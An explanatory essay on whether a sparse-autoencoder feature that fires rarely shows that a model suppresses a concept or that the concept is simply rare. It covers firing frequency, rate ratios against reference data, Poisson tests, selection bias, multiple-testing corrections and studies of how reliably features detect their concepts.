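# Rarely Firing Features: Evidence of a Suppressed Concept or of a Rare One

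## What firing frequency measures and what suppression would mean

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal activity. For each word or image patch it processes, a network produces long lists of numbers called activations. The individual entries in these lists, called neurons, seldom have a clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons, so each thing corresponds to a combination of neurons and each neuron takes part in many combinations.

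A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It represents the activations using thousands or millions of learned units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers can count how often each feature is active. Concluding from a low count that the model has a concept and avoids it requires several assumptions, none of which the count establishes.

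### From activations to features

Take a single token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and the activation vector $x$ that the model produces for it. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, multiplies $x$ by a matrix of learned weights, adds an offset and replaces every negative result with zero. This yields one number $f_i(x)$ for each feature $i$. Most of these numbers are zero, and a feature with a number above zero "fires". The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations. Each feature has a fixed direction $d_i$, and the decoder adds up the directions of the firing features in proportion to their strength. Training adjusts both halves to make the following loss small, on average, over a large stock of activations:

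$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the squared distance between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ keeps the encoder from producing neat labels that lose the original activation, while the penalty on the sum of feature activities keeps it from using many small activities on every example. Increasing the penalty's weight $\lambda$ makes fewer features fire. Some designs drop the penalty and instead keep the $K$ largest activities for each input, setting the rest to zero.

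The loss does not involve concepts. After training, a person or a language model names a feature by looking at the inputs on which it fires and proposing a description. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore distinguish a feature, which is a number that the autoencoder computes, from a concept, which is a quality, stated in ordinary language, that an input may or may not have. More training cannot fix every mismatch between the two. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if two concepts always occur together in the data, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

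### Rare by design

The firing frequency of a feature is the share of inputs on which it is active. For a collection of inputs $D$,

$$\nu_i = \frac{\text{number of inputs } x \text{ in } D \text{ with } f_i(x) > 0}{\text{number of inputs in } D}$$

Bricken and colleagues call firing frequency "feature density" and count over tokens. Other researchers count over whole documents or images. The choice matters because a feature for question marks might fire on one token in two hundred but on most documents. Researchers also use different cut-offs, with some counting any activity above zero and others requiring a minimum strength. Two published frequencies are comparable only if they use the same unit and cut-off.

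Low firing frequencies are normal, and a feature that fires on 0.05 percent of tokens is ordinary. The firing frequencies of all the features add up to the average number of features active per input, so the mean frequency is that number divided by the size of the dictionary (the whole set of features). *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) uses an autoencoder that keeps 64 of its 82,944 features per token, so the average feature fires on one token in 1,296, or 0.077 percent. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained much larger autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model made by Anthropic. Fewer than 300 features were active on the average token, and the largest dictionary had about 34 million, which puts the mean below one token in 110,000. The design reflects a plausible idea about data, that the internet covers an enormous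 range of concepts while any one sentence touches very few.

Some features with very low firing frequencies mean nothing. In the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, about 65 percent of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Bricken and colleagues found a separate cluster of features that fired on roughly one token in ten million, and almost none of these had a readable meaning. They suspected that the cluster was a by-product of training the autoencoder. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the work, was less sure. More than half of his features fell into such a cluster, almost all of them shared one direction, and the same direction came back when he changed the random seed. He could not interpret this direction. Either way, a list of a model's rarest features will include many with no readable meaning.

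### Whose features, and when they fire

Two different measurements are called firing frequency. One is based on the audited model's own activity. Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it for image generators in *RAIGen*. They have a model produce many images from one prompt, record its internal activity at the last step of generation, train an autoencoder on such recordings, and calculate the share of images on which each feature fires.

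The other measurement uses a reader model, a separate network through which the researcher passes the audited model's finished outputs. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) feed documents to Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, and record each feature's strongest activation in each document. The same reader model can process text from any source, including models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. However, its features describe what the outputs contain and provide no direct information about what the audited model represents or could have written.

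The reader's feature dictionary can also have gaps. Jiang and colleagues used a ready-made dictionary of 65,536 features from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and found labels for only 61,521 of them. They suggest this may be because Goodfire had removed many harmful features. An auditor who suspects a model of holding back harmful content might then be using a dictionary that lacks the relevant features. The reader also needs context to interpret an answer. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) points out that "Yes, you should do it" means one thing after a question about helping a friend and another after a question about hurting one, so it passes the prompt and answer to the reader together. If the count then covers both, a feature can fire on a concept that only the prompt mentions.

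The firing frequency of a model's own features also depends on whether it is measured while the model reads supplied text or while it writes. During reading, frequency depends mostly on the text, so a feature for glaciers will rarely fire on tax law, regardless of how the model tends to behave. During writing, it depends on the prompts, the model's choices and which part of the output is counted. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked a reasoning-related feature in each of two Llama models as they answered school mathematics problems. In both, activity peaked early in the answer and then fell quickly, so counting over the opening tokens would give a quite different frequency from counting over the whole answer.

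Firing during reading and firing during writing are also evidence about different things. A feature that fires when the model reads about a concept is some evidence that the model recognises it. Templeton and colleagues, who found features for deception, warn against inferring too much from this, since knowing about lies differs from being capable of lying and from actually lying. Nor does suppression have to lower how often a concept's feature fires during writing. If the suppression happens early in the network, the feature may not fire. If it happens after the layer under study, the feature may fire often even though the concept never appears in the text.

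### The inference in numbered form

Written out, the argument from a rarely firing feature to a suppressed concept runs as follows.

1. The feature fires rarely.
2. The feature tracks the concept.
3. The concept should appear more often than it does.
4. Therefore the model suppresses the concept.

The opening premise, that the feature fires rarely, needs a comparison, because nearly every feature fires rarely. It also needs enough inputs, because a concept that appears once in ten thousand outputs may be absent from a thousand by chance.

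It is much less certain that the feature tracks the concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranked the features of a small Gemma model from Google by how much more often they fired on reasoning text than on other text. None of the top hundred tracked reasoning, though their firing frequencies suggested they did. Tests showed that 96 of them responded to particular tokens that are common in reasoning text, and a closer analysis attributed the other four to confounds too.

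A feature can also track only part of its concept. The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues examined failed to fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. Counting only the main feature would therefore have undercounted the script. Firing frequency also depends on dictionary size. Templeton and colleagues report that a single "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven narrower ones in the largest. Each narrow feature covers only part of what the broad one did, so the measured frequency can drop when a researcher trains a bigger autoencoder, even though the model hasn't changed.

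Saying that the concept *should* appear more often requires a standard, and researchers do not agree on one. A natural choice is a reference distribution, meaning the data against which to judge the model's output, such as its training data, a set of real images, or an earlier version of the model. The rate ratio is then the concept's frequency in the outputs divided by its frequency in the reference distribution. Sreelatha and colleagues report that the training images for occupations such as "teacher" are close to balanced between men and women, yet the generated ones are heavily skewed. Instead of comparing outputs with the training data, however, their own method looks for attributes that are rare relative to the model's other outputs for the same prompt, and it scores attempts at correction by their distance from an even split. A model that faithfully copies a lopsided dataset would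 score poorly on balance even though it matches its data. Only a shortfall against the reference distribution suggests that the model has lost something between data and output.

Even if all three premises hold, they establish only under-production, meaning that the rate ratio is below one when the model receives contexts that match those of the reference data. Under-production is a statistical fact that leaves the cause open. To conclude that the concept is suppressed, we must also establish that the model has learned it well enough to produce it and that something in the model holds it back.

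### Five explanations

A feature can fire rarely for at least five reasons. In *natural rarity*, the concept is rare in the reference distribution and the model produces it at about that rate. In *weak learning*, the concept was so rare in training that the model never learned to produce it well. In *context mismatch*, the prompts call for the concept less often than the reference data do. In *missed detection*, the concept is present but the feature doesn't fire. In *suppression*, the model has learned the concept and could produce it, but under-produces it because something in the model inhibits it.

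Rarity in the training data can itself cause a model to under-produce a concept, so suppression and rarity are not cleanly opposed explanations, and they are not the only possible ones. A model trained on only a handful of examples of a concept may produce it less often than the data warrant, even if nothing suppresses it. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025), the most direct study of this question, found the largest mismatches between real and generated images among the rarer concepts.

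A dictionary is also less likely to have a feature for a rare concept. Templeton and colleagues checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had features. Names common in the training text almost always had one, and rare names mostly did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of a feature was slightly below one over the number of live features, so a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of about a billion live features to have that chance. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough on request, yet the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them. A missing or patchy feature is therefore a poor guide to what a model knows, especially for rare concepts, where suppression is most often suspected.

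Other evidence, however, suggests that low firing can be a good sign that a concept is simply rare. Sreelatha and colleagues built artificial data with known frequencies for every underlying factor, trained an autoencoder on it and matched its features to the factors. Across 20 runs, the rank correlation between firing frequency and true frequency averaged about 0.99. They describe this as a check under nearly ideal conditions. In real models, they add, a low frequency may reflect noise, so their method also requires a feature's images to differ in meaning from the average image. The artificial data contained no suppressed factors, so the experiment could not test whether firing frequency distinguishes a suppressed factor from a rare one.

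The image literature uses the word "suppressed" in ways that obscure this gap. Bohacek and colleagues score each concept from 0 to 1, with 0.5 marking equal prevalence in real and generated images, and call every concept below 0.1 a "suppressed" blindspot. The label describes a shortfall and implies no mechanism. They report on their project page that the models generally failed to produce the full concept in a stress test, which fits weak learning at least as well as a held-back ability. Sreelatha and colleagues apply the word to attributes that a model encodes but seldom expresses. Under their formal definition, an attribute qualifies if its probability is above zero and close to the lowest among the alternatives, so an attribute that the model reproduces at exactly its training-data rate can qualify. An auditor needs the narrower sense, a concept learned and held back, because only that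 sense supports a charge that training or design has hidden something the model can do.

### One concept, five histories

Suppose a language model writes 10,000 short descriptions of gardens, and a reader-model feature labelled "sundial" fires on 20 of them, or 0.2 percent. The auditor had expected sundials in about 1 percent. Each row of the table describes a situation that would produce this result, so the auditor can conclude little from the count alone.

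| Explanation | Sundials in reference data | Sundials actually in outputs | Rate ratio, matching contexts | Success when asked for a sundial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural rarity | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1 | 95% |
| Weak learning | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2 | 10% |
| Context mismatch | 1% overall, 0.2% for balconies | 0.2% | 1 | 95% |
| Missed detection | 1% | 1% | 1 | 95% |
| Suppression | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2 | 95% |

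Natural rarity means the auditor's expectation was wrong. Weak learning means the training data held perhaps 3,000 descriptions of gardens, 30 of them with a sundial, and the model never learned the concept properly, so when asked for a sundial it usually describes a clock or a birdbath. Context mismatch arises if half the reference descriptions are of historic gardens, 1.8 percent of which have a sundial, and half are of balconies, 0.2 percent of which do, but every prompt asked for a balcony. Missed detection means the model writes about sundials as often as people do, but the feature fires on only one in five of its mentions. Suppression means the model describes sundials well when asked, but some later round of training has made it avoid them otherwise.

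Weak learning and suppression differ only in the last column, which is not always a reliable way to distinguish them. If suppression of the sundial concept were strong enough, the model would also fail the direct request, and its behavior would be the same in both cases. Telling them apart would then take evidence about the model's history or internals.

Nor do the explanations exclude one another. Leaving false alarms aside, and with matching contexts,

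$$\text{firing frequency} = \text{reference rate} \times \text{rate ratio} \times \text{sensitivity}$$

where sensitivity is the share of real occurrences on which the feature fires. With a reference rate of 1 percent, a count of 0.2 percent fits a rate ratio of 0.2 and a perfect feature. It fits a rate ratio of 1 and a sensitivity of 20 percent equally well, and also a model that writes half as many sundials as it should, seen through a feature that finds 40 percent of them. Running the same feature over the reference data helps, since the sensitivity then cancels from the comparison, provided that it is the same for both sets of text. If people write "sundial" and the model prefers "a bronze dial that tells the hour by its shadow", a feature that responds mainly to the word will show a shortage of sundials where there is only a difference in style.

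## What chance alone produces when a concept is rare

The sundial example fixed the true rates in advance. An auditor has only counts from samples, and chance alone makes the counts of a rare concept vary widely. Before attributing a shortage to the model, the auditor needs to know how large a shortage would arise by chance if the model had changed nothing.

### A count needs a reference count

Suppose a concept appears in $x_G$ of $n_G$ generated images and in $x_R$ of $n_R$ reference images. The estimated rate ratio is

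$$\hat{r} = \frac{x_G / n_G}{x_R / n_R}$$

When a concept appears in two of 10,000 generated images, the ratio of its generated frequency to its reference frequency is 1 if it also appears in two of 10,000 reference images, and 0.1 if it appears in 20. The generated count is the same in both cases, so that count alone is not evidence of under-production.

The size of the counts determines how far to trust the ratio. If each of $n$ images independently has a small probability $p$ of containing the concept, the number of sightings $X$ closely follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu = np$:

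$$P(X = k) = \frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}$$

A Poisson count with mean $\mu$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\mu}$. A concept with an expected count of 100 will usually appear between 80 and 120 times. A concept with an expected count of one will be missing from 37 percent of samples and appear three or more times in 8 percent.

The classical test for comparing two Poisson rates treats the total number of sightings as fixed. If the two sets are the same size and the rates are equal, each sighting is equally likely to come from either set, like the toss of a fair coin. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) points out that this holds whatever the shared rate is, so the auditor doesn't need to know it. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction, when the true rates are equal. If all $r$ sightings fall in the reference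 set, the p-value is $2 \times (1/2)^r$.

Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, give the example of a buyer of clover seed who finds no seeds of dodder, a weed, in a sample taken before shipping and three in an equal sample taken on arrival. The classical test gives a p-value of 0.25 and their own, less conservative test gives 0.088, so neither result falls below the customary 5 percent. When one count is zero, the other must be at least six for the classical test to fall below that threshold (p = 0.031), so a concept that appears five times in the real images and never in the generated ones falls short. With more reference sightings, a zero can be strong evidence. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* makes the same point about drug trials, where no adverse events in the treated group is clear evidence of protection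 if the control group had a moderate number.

### How choosing concepts creates a shortage

Lopsided counts become much more common when the auditor uses the data to decide which concepts to compare. Suppose 32,000 concepts each have a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 in both real and generated images, and the auditor draws 10,000 images of each kind. (Bohacek and colleagues used these numbers of concepts and images, although real concepts differ widely in how common they are.) Each concept's count in each set is then roughly Poisson with mean 1. The auditor drops every concept that never appears in the real set, because the ratio is undefined when the real count is zero.

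The share of concepts that survive is

$$P(X_R \geq 1) = 1 - e^{-1} = 0.632$$

or about 20,200 of the 32,000. Dropping the concepts with no real sightings removes concepts but no sightings, so the survivors have a higher average:

$$E[X_R \mid X_R \geq 1] = \frac{1}{0.632} = 1.58$$

The generated images are a separate sample, so their counts do not depend on which concepts happened to appear in the real sample, and the survivors' average generated count is still 1. The apparent rate ratio is therefore 1/1.58, or 0.63, and 37 percent of the surviving concepts, about 7,400, never appear in the generated set, even though the model suppressed nothing. About 7,400 other concepts appear in the generated set but not in the real one. These would have offset the missing ones, but the auditor's filter removed them.

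Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The filter keeps concepts that by chance appeared more often than expected in the real sample, and there is no reason for that to happen again in the generated one. Averaging over more concepts doesn't help, because the error is in one direction. The concepts that pass the filter have about 32,000 real sightings in total and 20,200 generated ones, a gap of roughly fifty standard errors. An auditor who ran a significance test without accounting for the selection would almost certainly find under-production. A stricter filter makes the bias worse. If the auditor keeps only concepts with at least three real sightings, their average real count is 3.29 and the apparent ratio falls to 0.30.

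If concepts have an expected count of $\mu$ in each set and only those seen at least once are kept, the apparent ratio is $1 - e^{-\mu}$. The ratio is 0.10 when $\mu$ is 0.1, 0.95 when it is 3 and above 0.99 when it is 5, so the artificial shortage is worst for the rarest concepts. Any graph of mismatch against frequency, such as the one Bohacek and colleagues draw, needs to be compared with the graph that chance alone would produce.

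The figure of 0.63 assumes that chance affects the real and generated samples independently, so it is too low when the auditor generates each image from the caption of a real one. A caption that mentions a bird feeder tends to put one in both pictures, so if the real sample happens to contain unusually many bird feeders, the generated sample will tend to as well. If half of all sightings came from captions that a faithful model reproduces exactly, and the other half were independent, the apparent ratio would be 0.82.

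### What a count of zero leaves open

Some concepts never appear in the generated set. The true rate might then be zero or merely low, and the usual bound follows from asking how high it could be before a run of $n$ images without a sighting became surprising. The probability of such a run is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 percent and taking logarithms gives

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

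For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. This is called the rule of three. After no sightings in $n$ independent samples, the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the rate is about $3/n$. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reading reports of more than 30 patients operated on without complications.

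Finding no examples of a concept in 10,000 generated images is compatible with rates up to 3 in 10,000. That is three times the true rate in the example above, so the model could even be producing the concept too often. The auditor would have to examine 30,000 images without finding the concept to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a medical case with the same structure. An old contrast agent used in radiology caused serious reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. In a report on a new agent, none of 167 patients had a reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk is at most 1.8 percent, an upper bound twelve times the old agent's risk. If the new agent were as dangerous as the old one, there would still be a 78 percent chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients.

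The bound also assumes that the observer would have noticed the event. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If a feature fires on only half of the concept's real occurrences, the auditor's bound doubles to $6/n$.

### Updating on a zero

The auditor needs a prior, which is a probability assigned before seeing the data, and Bayes' rule to update it in order to calculate the probability that the model's rate has fallen. A confidence bound does not give that probability.

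Suppose long records establish the reference rate at 1 in 10,000. The auditor considers two possibilities. Either the model produces the concept at that rate, or something has cut the rate tenfold, to 1 in 100,000. The auditor gives the cut a prior probability of 5 percent, which is odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. In 10,000 outputs the expected number of sightings is 1 without the cut and 0.1 with it, so the probabilities of seeing none are $e^{-1} = 0.368$ and $e^{-0.1} = 0.905$. Their ratio measures how strongly the zero favours the cut:

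$$\frac{e^{-0.1}}{e^{-1}} = e^{0.9} = 2.46$$

Multiplying the prior odds by 2.46 gives posterior odds of 0.129, or a probability of 11 percent. The same calculation for larger samples gives the following results.

| Outputs with no sighting | Probability of this if rate is unchanged | Probability of this if rate is cut tenfold | Probability of the cut, from a 5% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 90.5% | 11% |
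| 30,000 | 5.0% | 74.1% | 44% |
| 100,000 | 0.0045% | 36.8% | 99.8% |

If the concept never appears in 30,000 outputs, an unchanged rate can be rejected at the usual 5 percent level, but the cut is still less likely than not because its prior probability was low. At 100,000 outputs, the probability of the cut would be 98 percent even if the concept had appeared once.

The prior matters less as the sample grows. After 10,000 outputs without the concept, an auditor who started at 0.5 percent would reach only 1.2 percent, while one who started at 20 percent would reach 38 percent. After 100,000, the first would be at 98 percent and the second above 99.9 percent. Winkler and colleagues found that even priors meant to be neutral can give very different results in small samples with no events. With ten patients and no reactions, the upper 95 percent limit on the risk ranged from almost zero to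 24 percent, depending on the prior. They recommend basing the prior on what is known. For rare concepts, this means stating an estimate of how often models under-produce concepts in general, which nobody has measured well.

The 99.8 percent is the probability of under-production from any cause. Suppose the auditor had split the original 5 percent into 4 percentage points for weak learning and 1 for suppression, with each predicting a tenfold cut. Both explanations predict the same number of sightings, so finding none raises their probabilities in the same proportion. After 100,000 outputs, weak learning is at about 80 percent and suppression at about 20 percent. The ratio is still four to one, and a million more outputs of the same kind would not change it.

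### How many sightings a test needs

A model might produce a concept half as often as it should, a less drastic cut than tenfold. Before collecting any images, researchers can calculate how many they need to detect this. They usually design the test to wrongly report a difference in 5 percent of cases where the rates are equal (the false-alarm rate) and to find a real difference of the stated size 80 percent of the time (the power).

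The calculation is easiest with square roots, because the square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about 1/2 unless its mean is very small. *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, by Gu, Ng and colleagues, used simulations to compare five tests based on the normal distribution. The test on square roots kept its false-alarm rate closest to the intended 5 percent.

Let the expected reference count be $m$ and the expected generated count $m/2$, from sets of equal size. The difference between the two square roots has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/4 + 1/4} = 0.707$. The true difference must exceed zero by 1.96 of these standard deviations to cross the 5 percent threshold (counting differences in either direction), and by a further 0.84 to cross it 80 percent of the time:

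$$\sqrt{m} - \sqrt{m/2} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.707 = 1.98$$

The left side is $0.293\sqrt{m}$, so $\sqrt{m} = 6.76$ and $m$ is about 46. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that means 460,000 images in each set.

Other standard formulas give similar answers. Two that Gu and colleagues list require 47 and 49 reference sightings, compared with roughly 50 for the coin-toss test. Peña (2012) explains the gap in *Sample Sizes to Compare Two Poisson Rates*. Sample sizes based on the coin-toss test guarantee the desired power but are larger than necessary, while those based on a normal approximation are smaller and can fall slightly short of that power. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson calculated exact requirements for a test that looks for a difference in one direction only, which is easier to pass, and arrived at 40 events against 20 for a halved rate.

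Detecting a halving at this rate would thus take about 46 times as many images as the 10,000 in each set. Ten thousand are too few even if the model never produces the concept, because the test then requires at least six sightings in the reference set, and a count with mean 1 reaches six in fewer than one in a thousand samples. Bohacek and colleagues concede that 10,000 images may not capture the long tail of rare concepts. Their mathematical error bound limits the absolute error in their 0-to-1 score, not the error in a rate ratio.

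The auditor needs fewer images if they can count the concept across the whole training set instead of sampling it. *Missing data as data* similarly argues that a zero from nearly an entire population is better evidence of absence than a zero from a small part of it. A full count gives the exact reference rate, so only the generated count varies by chance. The auditor then needs 23 expected sightings instead of 46, which takes 230,000 generated images.

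Repetition has the opposite effect. The Poisson formula assumes that sightings are independent. Near-duplicate images violate this assumption, as do six mentions of a sundial in one document. If every sighting came in a group of five copies, the auditor would need five times as many sightings. This is a reason to count documents or distinct images instead of tokens.

### Testing thousands of concepts at once

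A 5 percent false-alarm rate is tolerable for one concept chosen in advance, but across 32,000 common concepts whose rates haven't changed, it produces about 1,600 false alarms. Reporting only the most striking cases makes the problem worse. If 32,000 unaffected concepts each have an expected count of 46 in both sets, the most extreme apparent shortage works out to about 67 real sightings against 29 generated ones, a ratio of 0.43. Someone who saw only that concept would wrongly conclude that the model had more than halved its rate.

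The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For 32,000 concepts, each test must reach a p-value of 0.05/32,000, or 1.6 in a million. The 1.96 in the power calculation becomes 4.80, and the required number of reference sightings rises from 46 to 186, which requires about 1.9 million images per set. More drastic changes require much smaller samples to detect.

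| True change in the model's rate | Reference sightings, one concept tested | Images per set at 1 in 10,000 | Reference sightings, 32,000 concepts tested | Images per set at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 46 | 460,000 | 186 | 1.9 million |
| Cut tenfold | 11 | 110,000 | 39 | 390,000 |
| Cut to zero | 8 | 80,000 | 25 | 250,000 |

The lower two rows use the coin-toss test, because the square-root approximation breaks down when the generated count is close to zero.

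Bonferroni protects against even a single false alarm anywhere in the list, which is stricter than most audits need. An auditor drawing up candidates for closer study can accept a few mistakes if they are a small share of the list. The expected share of false alarms among all reported differences is the false discovery rate. The usual way to control it, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest rank $i$ at which

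$$p_{(i)} \leq \frac{i}{m}\, q$$

where $q$ is the acceptable share, and reports every concept up to that rank. The threshold adapts to the data, becoming more lenient when many concepts have small p-values. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent and under some forms of positive dependence between them.

Suppose the model has halved the frequency of 1,000 of the 32,000 concepts and left the other 31,000 alone. Uncorrected tests with 80 percent power would flag 800 of the halved concepts along with 1,550 unchanged ones, so two thirds of the flagged concepts would be false alarms. Controlling the false discovery rate at 5 percent would flag about 840 concepts, of which roughly 40 would be false alarms. The p-value threshold would then be about 0.0013, which requires about 96 reference sightings per concept, or 960,000 images per set, half the Bonferroni figure but still far more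 than 10,000.

Existing tools for comparing image sets work well at rates where these limits hardly apply. In *LatentDiff*, Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) rank features by how much their activity differs between two sets of images and take the top five for each set. They tested this method on pairs of photo collections in which one contained at least 100 images of some object, such as a surfboard, and the other contained none. Its success did not depend reliably on how rare the object was, but the objects made up roughly 5 to 50 percent of the collections, and at least about 1 percent in a larger experiment with over a million images. A difference of 100 images against none would easily pass even the Bonferroni threshold, which requires only 21 against none. For an object that appears in 1 in 10,000 images, the outcome could be very different, because the method selects five features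 for each set even if the sets differ only by chance.

### Fresh samples for chosen concepts

Neither correction accounts for the selection effect. Both require that, when the rates are equal, a p-value falls below 0.05, for example, at most 5% of the time. This isn't true if the auditor picked the concept because its count in the same real images happened to be unusual. The remedy is to choose concepts on one sample and test them on another.

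Return to the 20,200 concepts that appeared at least once in the first 10,000 real images. The auditor draws a second, independent set of 10,000 real images and counts again. Writing $X_{R1}$ and $X_{R2}$ for a concept's counts in the two sets,

$$E[X_{R2} \mid X_{R1} \geq 1] = E[X_{R2}] = 1$$

The first equality holds because the new images are independent of the ones that determined the choice. The average generated count is also 1, so the apparent ratio returns from 0.63 to 1. The auditor must keep the concepts that are missing from the second real set, since dropping them would reintroduce the filter. Their individual ratios would have a zero in the denominator, so it is better to compare total counts or use the coin-toss test than to average the ratios.

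When true rates differ between concepts, the first sample will favour the more common ones. This does no harm, because the fresh counts still reflect each concept's true rate in each set. But if the auditor chose concepts for an apparent shortage, the generated counts also influenced the choice, so both sets need replacing. The new generated images also need new prompts, because rerunning the old ones would repeat whatever was unusual about them.

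Splitting the data leaves fewer sightings in each sample, but it also reduces the number of tests. An auditor who uses the first sample to pick 200 candidates has to correct for only 200 tests in the second. With a Bonferroni correction, detecting a halved rate then takes about 118 reference sightings instead of 186. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that still requires 1.2 million fresh images in each set.

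## Tests of whether the feature detects the concept

Larger samples and fresh images make the firing count more precise by reducing the role of chance. Interpreting the count also requires knowing how often the feature misses the concept and how often it fires when the concept is absent. The studies that measure these errors mostly leave out the rarest features.

### From firings back to the concept

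The formula used for the sundials left out false alarms. With them included, a feature's firing frequency $\nu$ is

$$\nu = c\,s + (1 - c)\,a$$

where $c$ is the share of inputs that contain the concept, $s$ is the feature's sensitivity, and $a$ is its false-alarm rate, the share of inputs without the concept on which it fires anyway.

A small $a$ hardly matters for a common concept, but when the concept is rare, almost every input lacks it and the second term can outweigh the first. Suppose a concept occurs in 1 of every 10,000 inputs, and a feature with a sensitivity of 0.6 fires wrongly on 1 in 10,000. The feature fires 1.6 times per 10,000 inputs, and only 0.6 of those firings are correct. If the model halves its use of the concept, the frequency falls to 1.3, a drop of 19 percent. If the model abandons the concept, the feature still fires once per 10,000 inputs, about 62 percent as often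 as before. Distinguishing 1.6 from 1.3 firings per 10,000 requires about 2.5 million images per set by the square-root calculation used earlier, compared with 460,000 for a perfect feature.

False alarms can therefore hide a real shortage of the concept in the model's outputs. The feature can also indicate a shortage that doesn't exist if it detects the concept less reliably in the outputs than in the reference data. Suppose the concept is equally common in both and false alarms are negligible. If the feature detects 60 percent of the concept's occurrences in the reference data but only 30 percent in the outputs, it will fire half as often on the outputs.

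Researchers usually check a feature by reading the inputs on which it fires. Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate such inputs from 0 to 3 for how well they fit the feature's description. Rating only these inputs catches false alarms but misses cases where the feature should have fired and didn't.

Automated interpretability scores include some inputs on which the feature is inactive, but if the concept is rare, these inputs rarely reveal occurrences that the feature missed. In the version that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a language model reads a feature's description and predicts which of 100 passages activate it. Fifty of them do, and the other fifty are drawn at random from passages on which the feature is inactive. If the concept occurs in 1 passage in 10,000, the chance that any of the fifty inactive passages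 contains it is at most half a percent. A feature that missed 40 percent of the concept's occurrences could therefore still get a near-perfect score.

### How often a readable feature misses

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for misses directly. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages on which it fired and had OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1-mini write ten new passages of the same kind. The feature's score is the share of the ten on which it fires. They gave GPT-4.1-mini no description of the feature, because a vague one could produce off-target passages and make a good feature look insensitive.

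Tian and colleagues applied the method to a public dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half of the new passages or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new passages were at fault, they asked people to compare them with a feature's real examples without knowing which were which. The annotators judged 79 percent of the passages that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of the passages that had activated it.

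Most readable features in the test detected their own kind of text, with 82 exceptions out of 1,347 (6 percent). It is much less clear whether rare features do. Tian and colleagues required at least 15 firings in two million tokens, which excluded any feature that fires on fewer than 1 token in 133,000. This requirement and a second filter removed 79 percent of the sampled features. Among the rest, sensitivity had almost no correlation with frequency (−0.06), but that result can't be extended to the excluded features.

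Their score is also too narrow for an auditor's needs. The new passages imitate the feature's own examples, so a feature that responds only to the word "sundial" could score 100 percent while missing every description of a sundial that avoids the word.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on GPT-2, a small older model from OpenAI, and measured how often a feature that fires on a text still fires on a paraphrase of it. As they enlarged the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 features and allowed more features to fire at once, the average for rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while common features stayed above 0.95. They defined "rare" as firing on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs, which is very common for research on rare features. They had too few examples of anything rarer.

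They attribute this to the rule that keeps only the $K$ largest activations for each input. A feature just above the cut-off can drop out because another feature's activation rises slightly, even if its own hasn't changed. When the input was paraphrased, features closest to the cut-off disappeared 94 percent of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6 percent of the time. Raising $K$ from 32 to 128 put more features near the cut-off and lowered the rare features' sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.497, although reconstruction improved. With $K$ fixed, the size of the dictionary made almost no difference.

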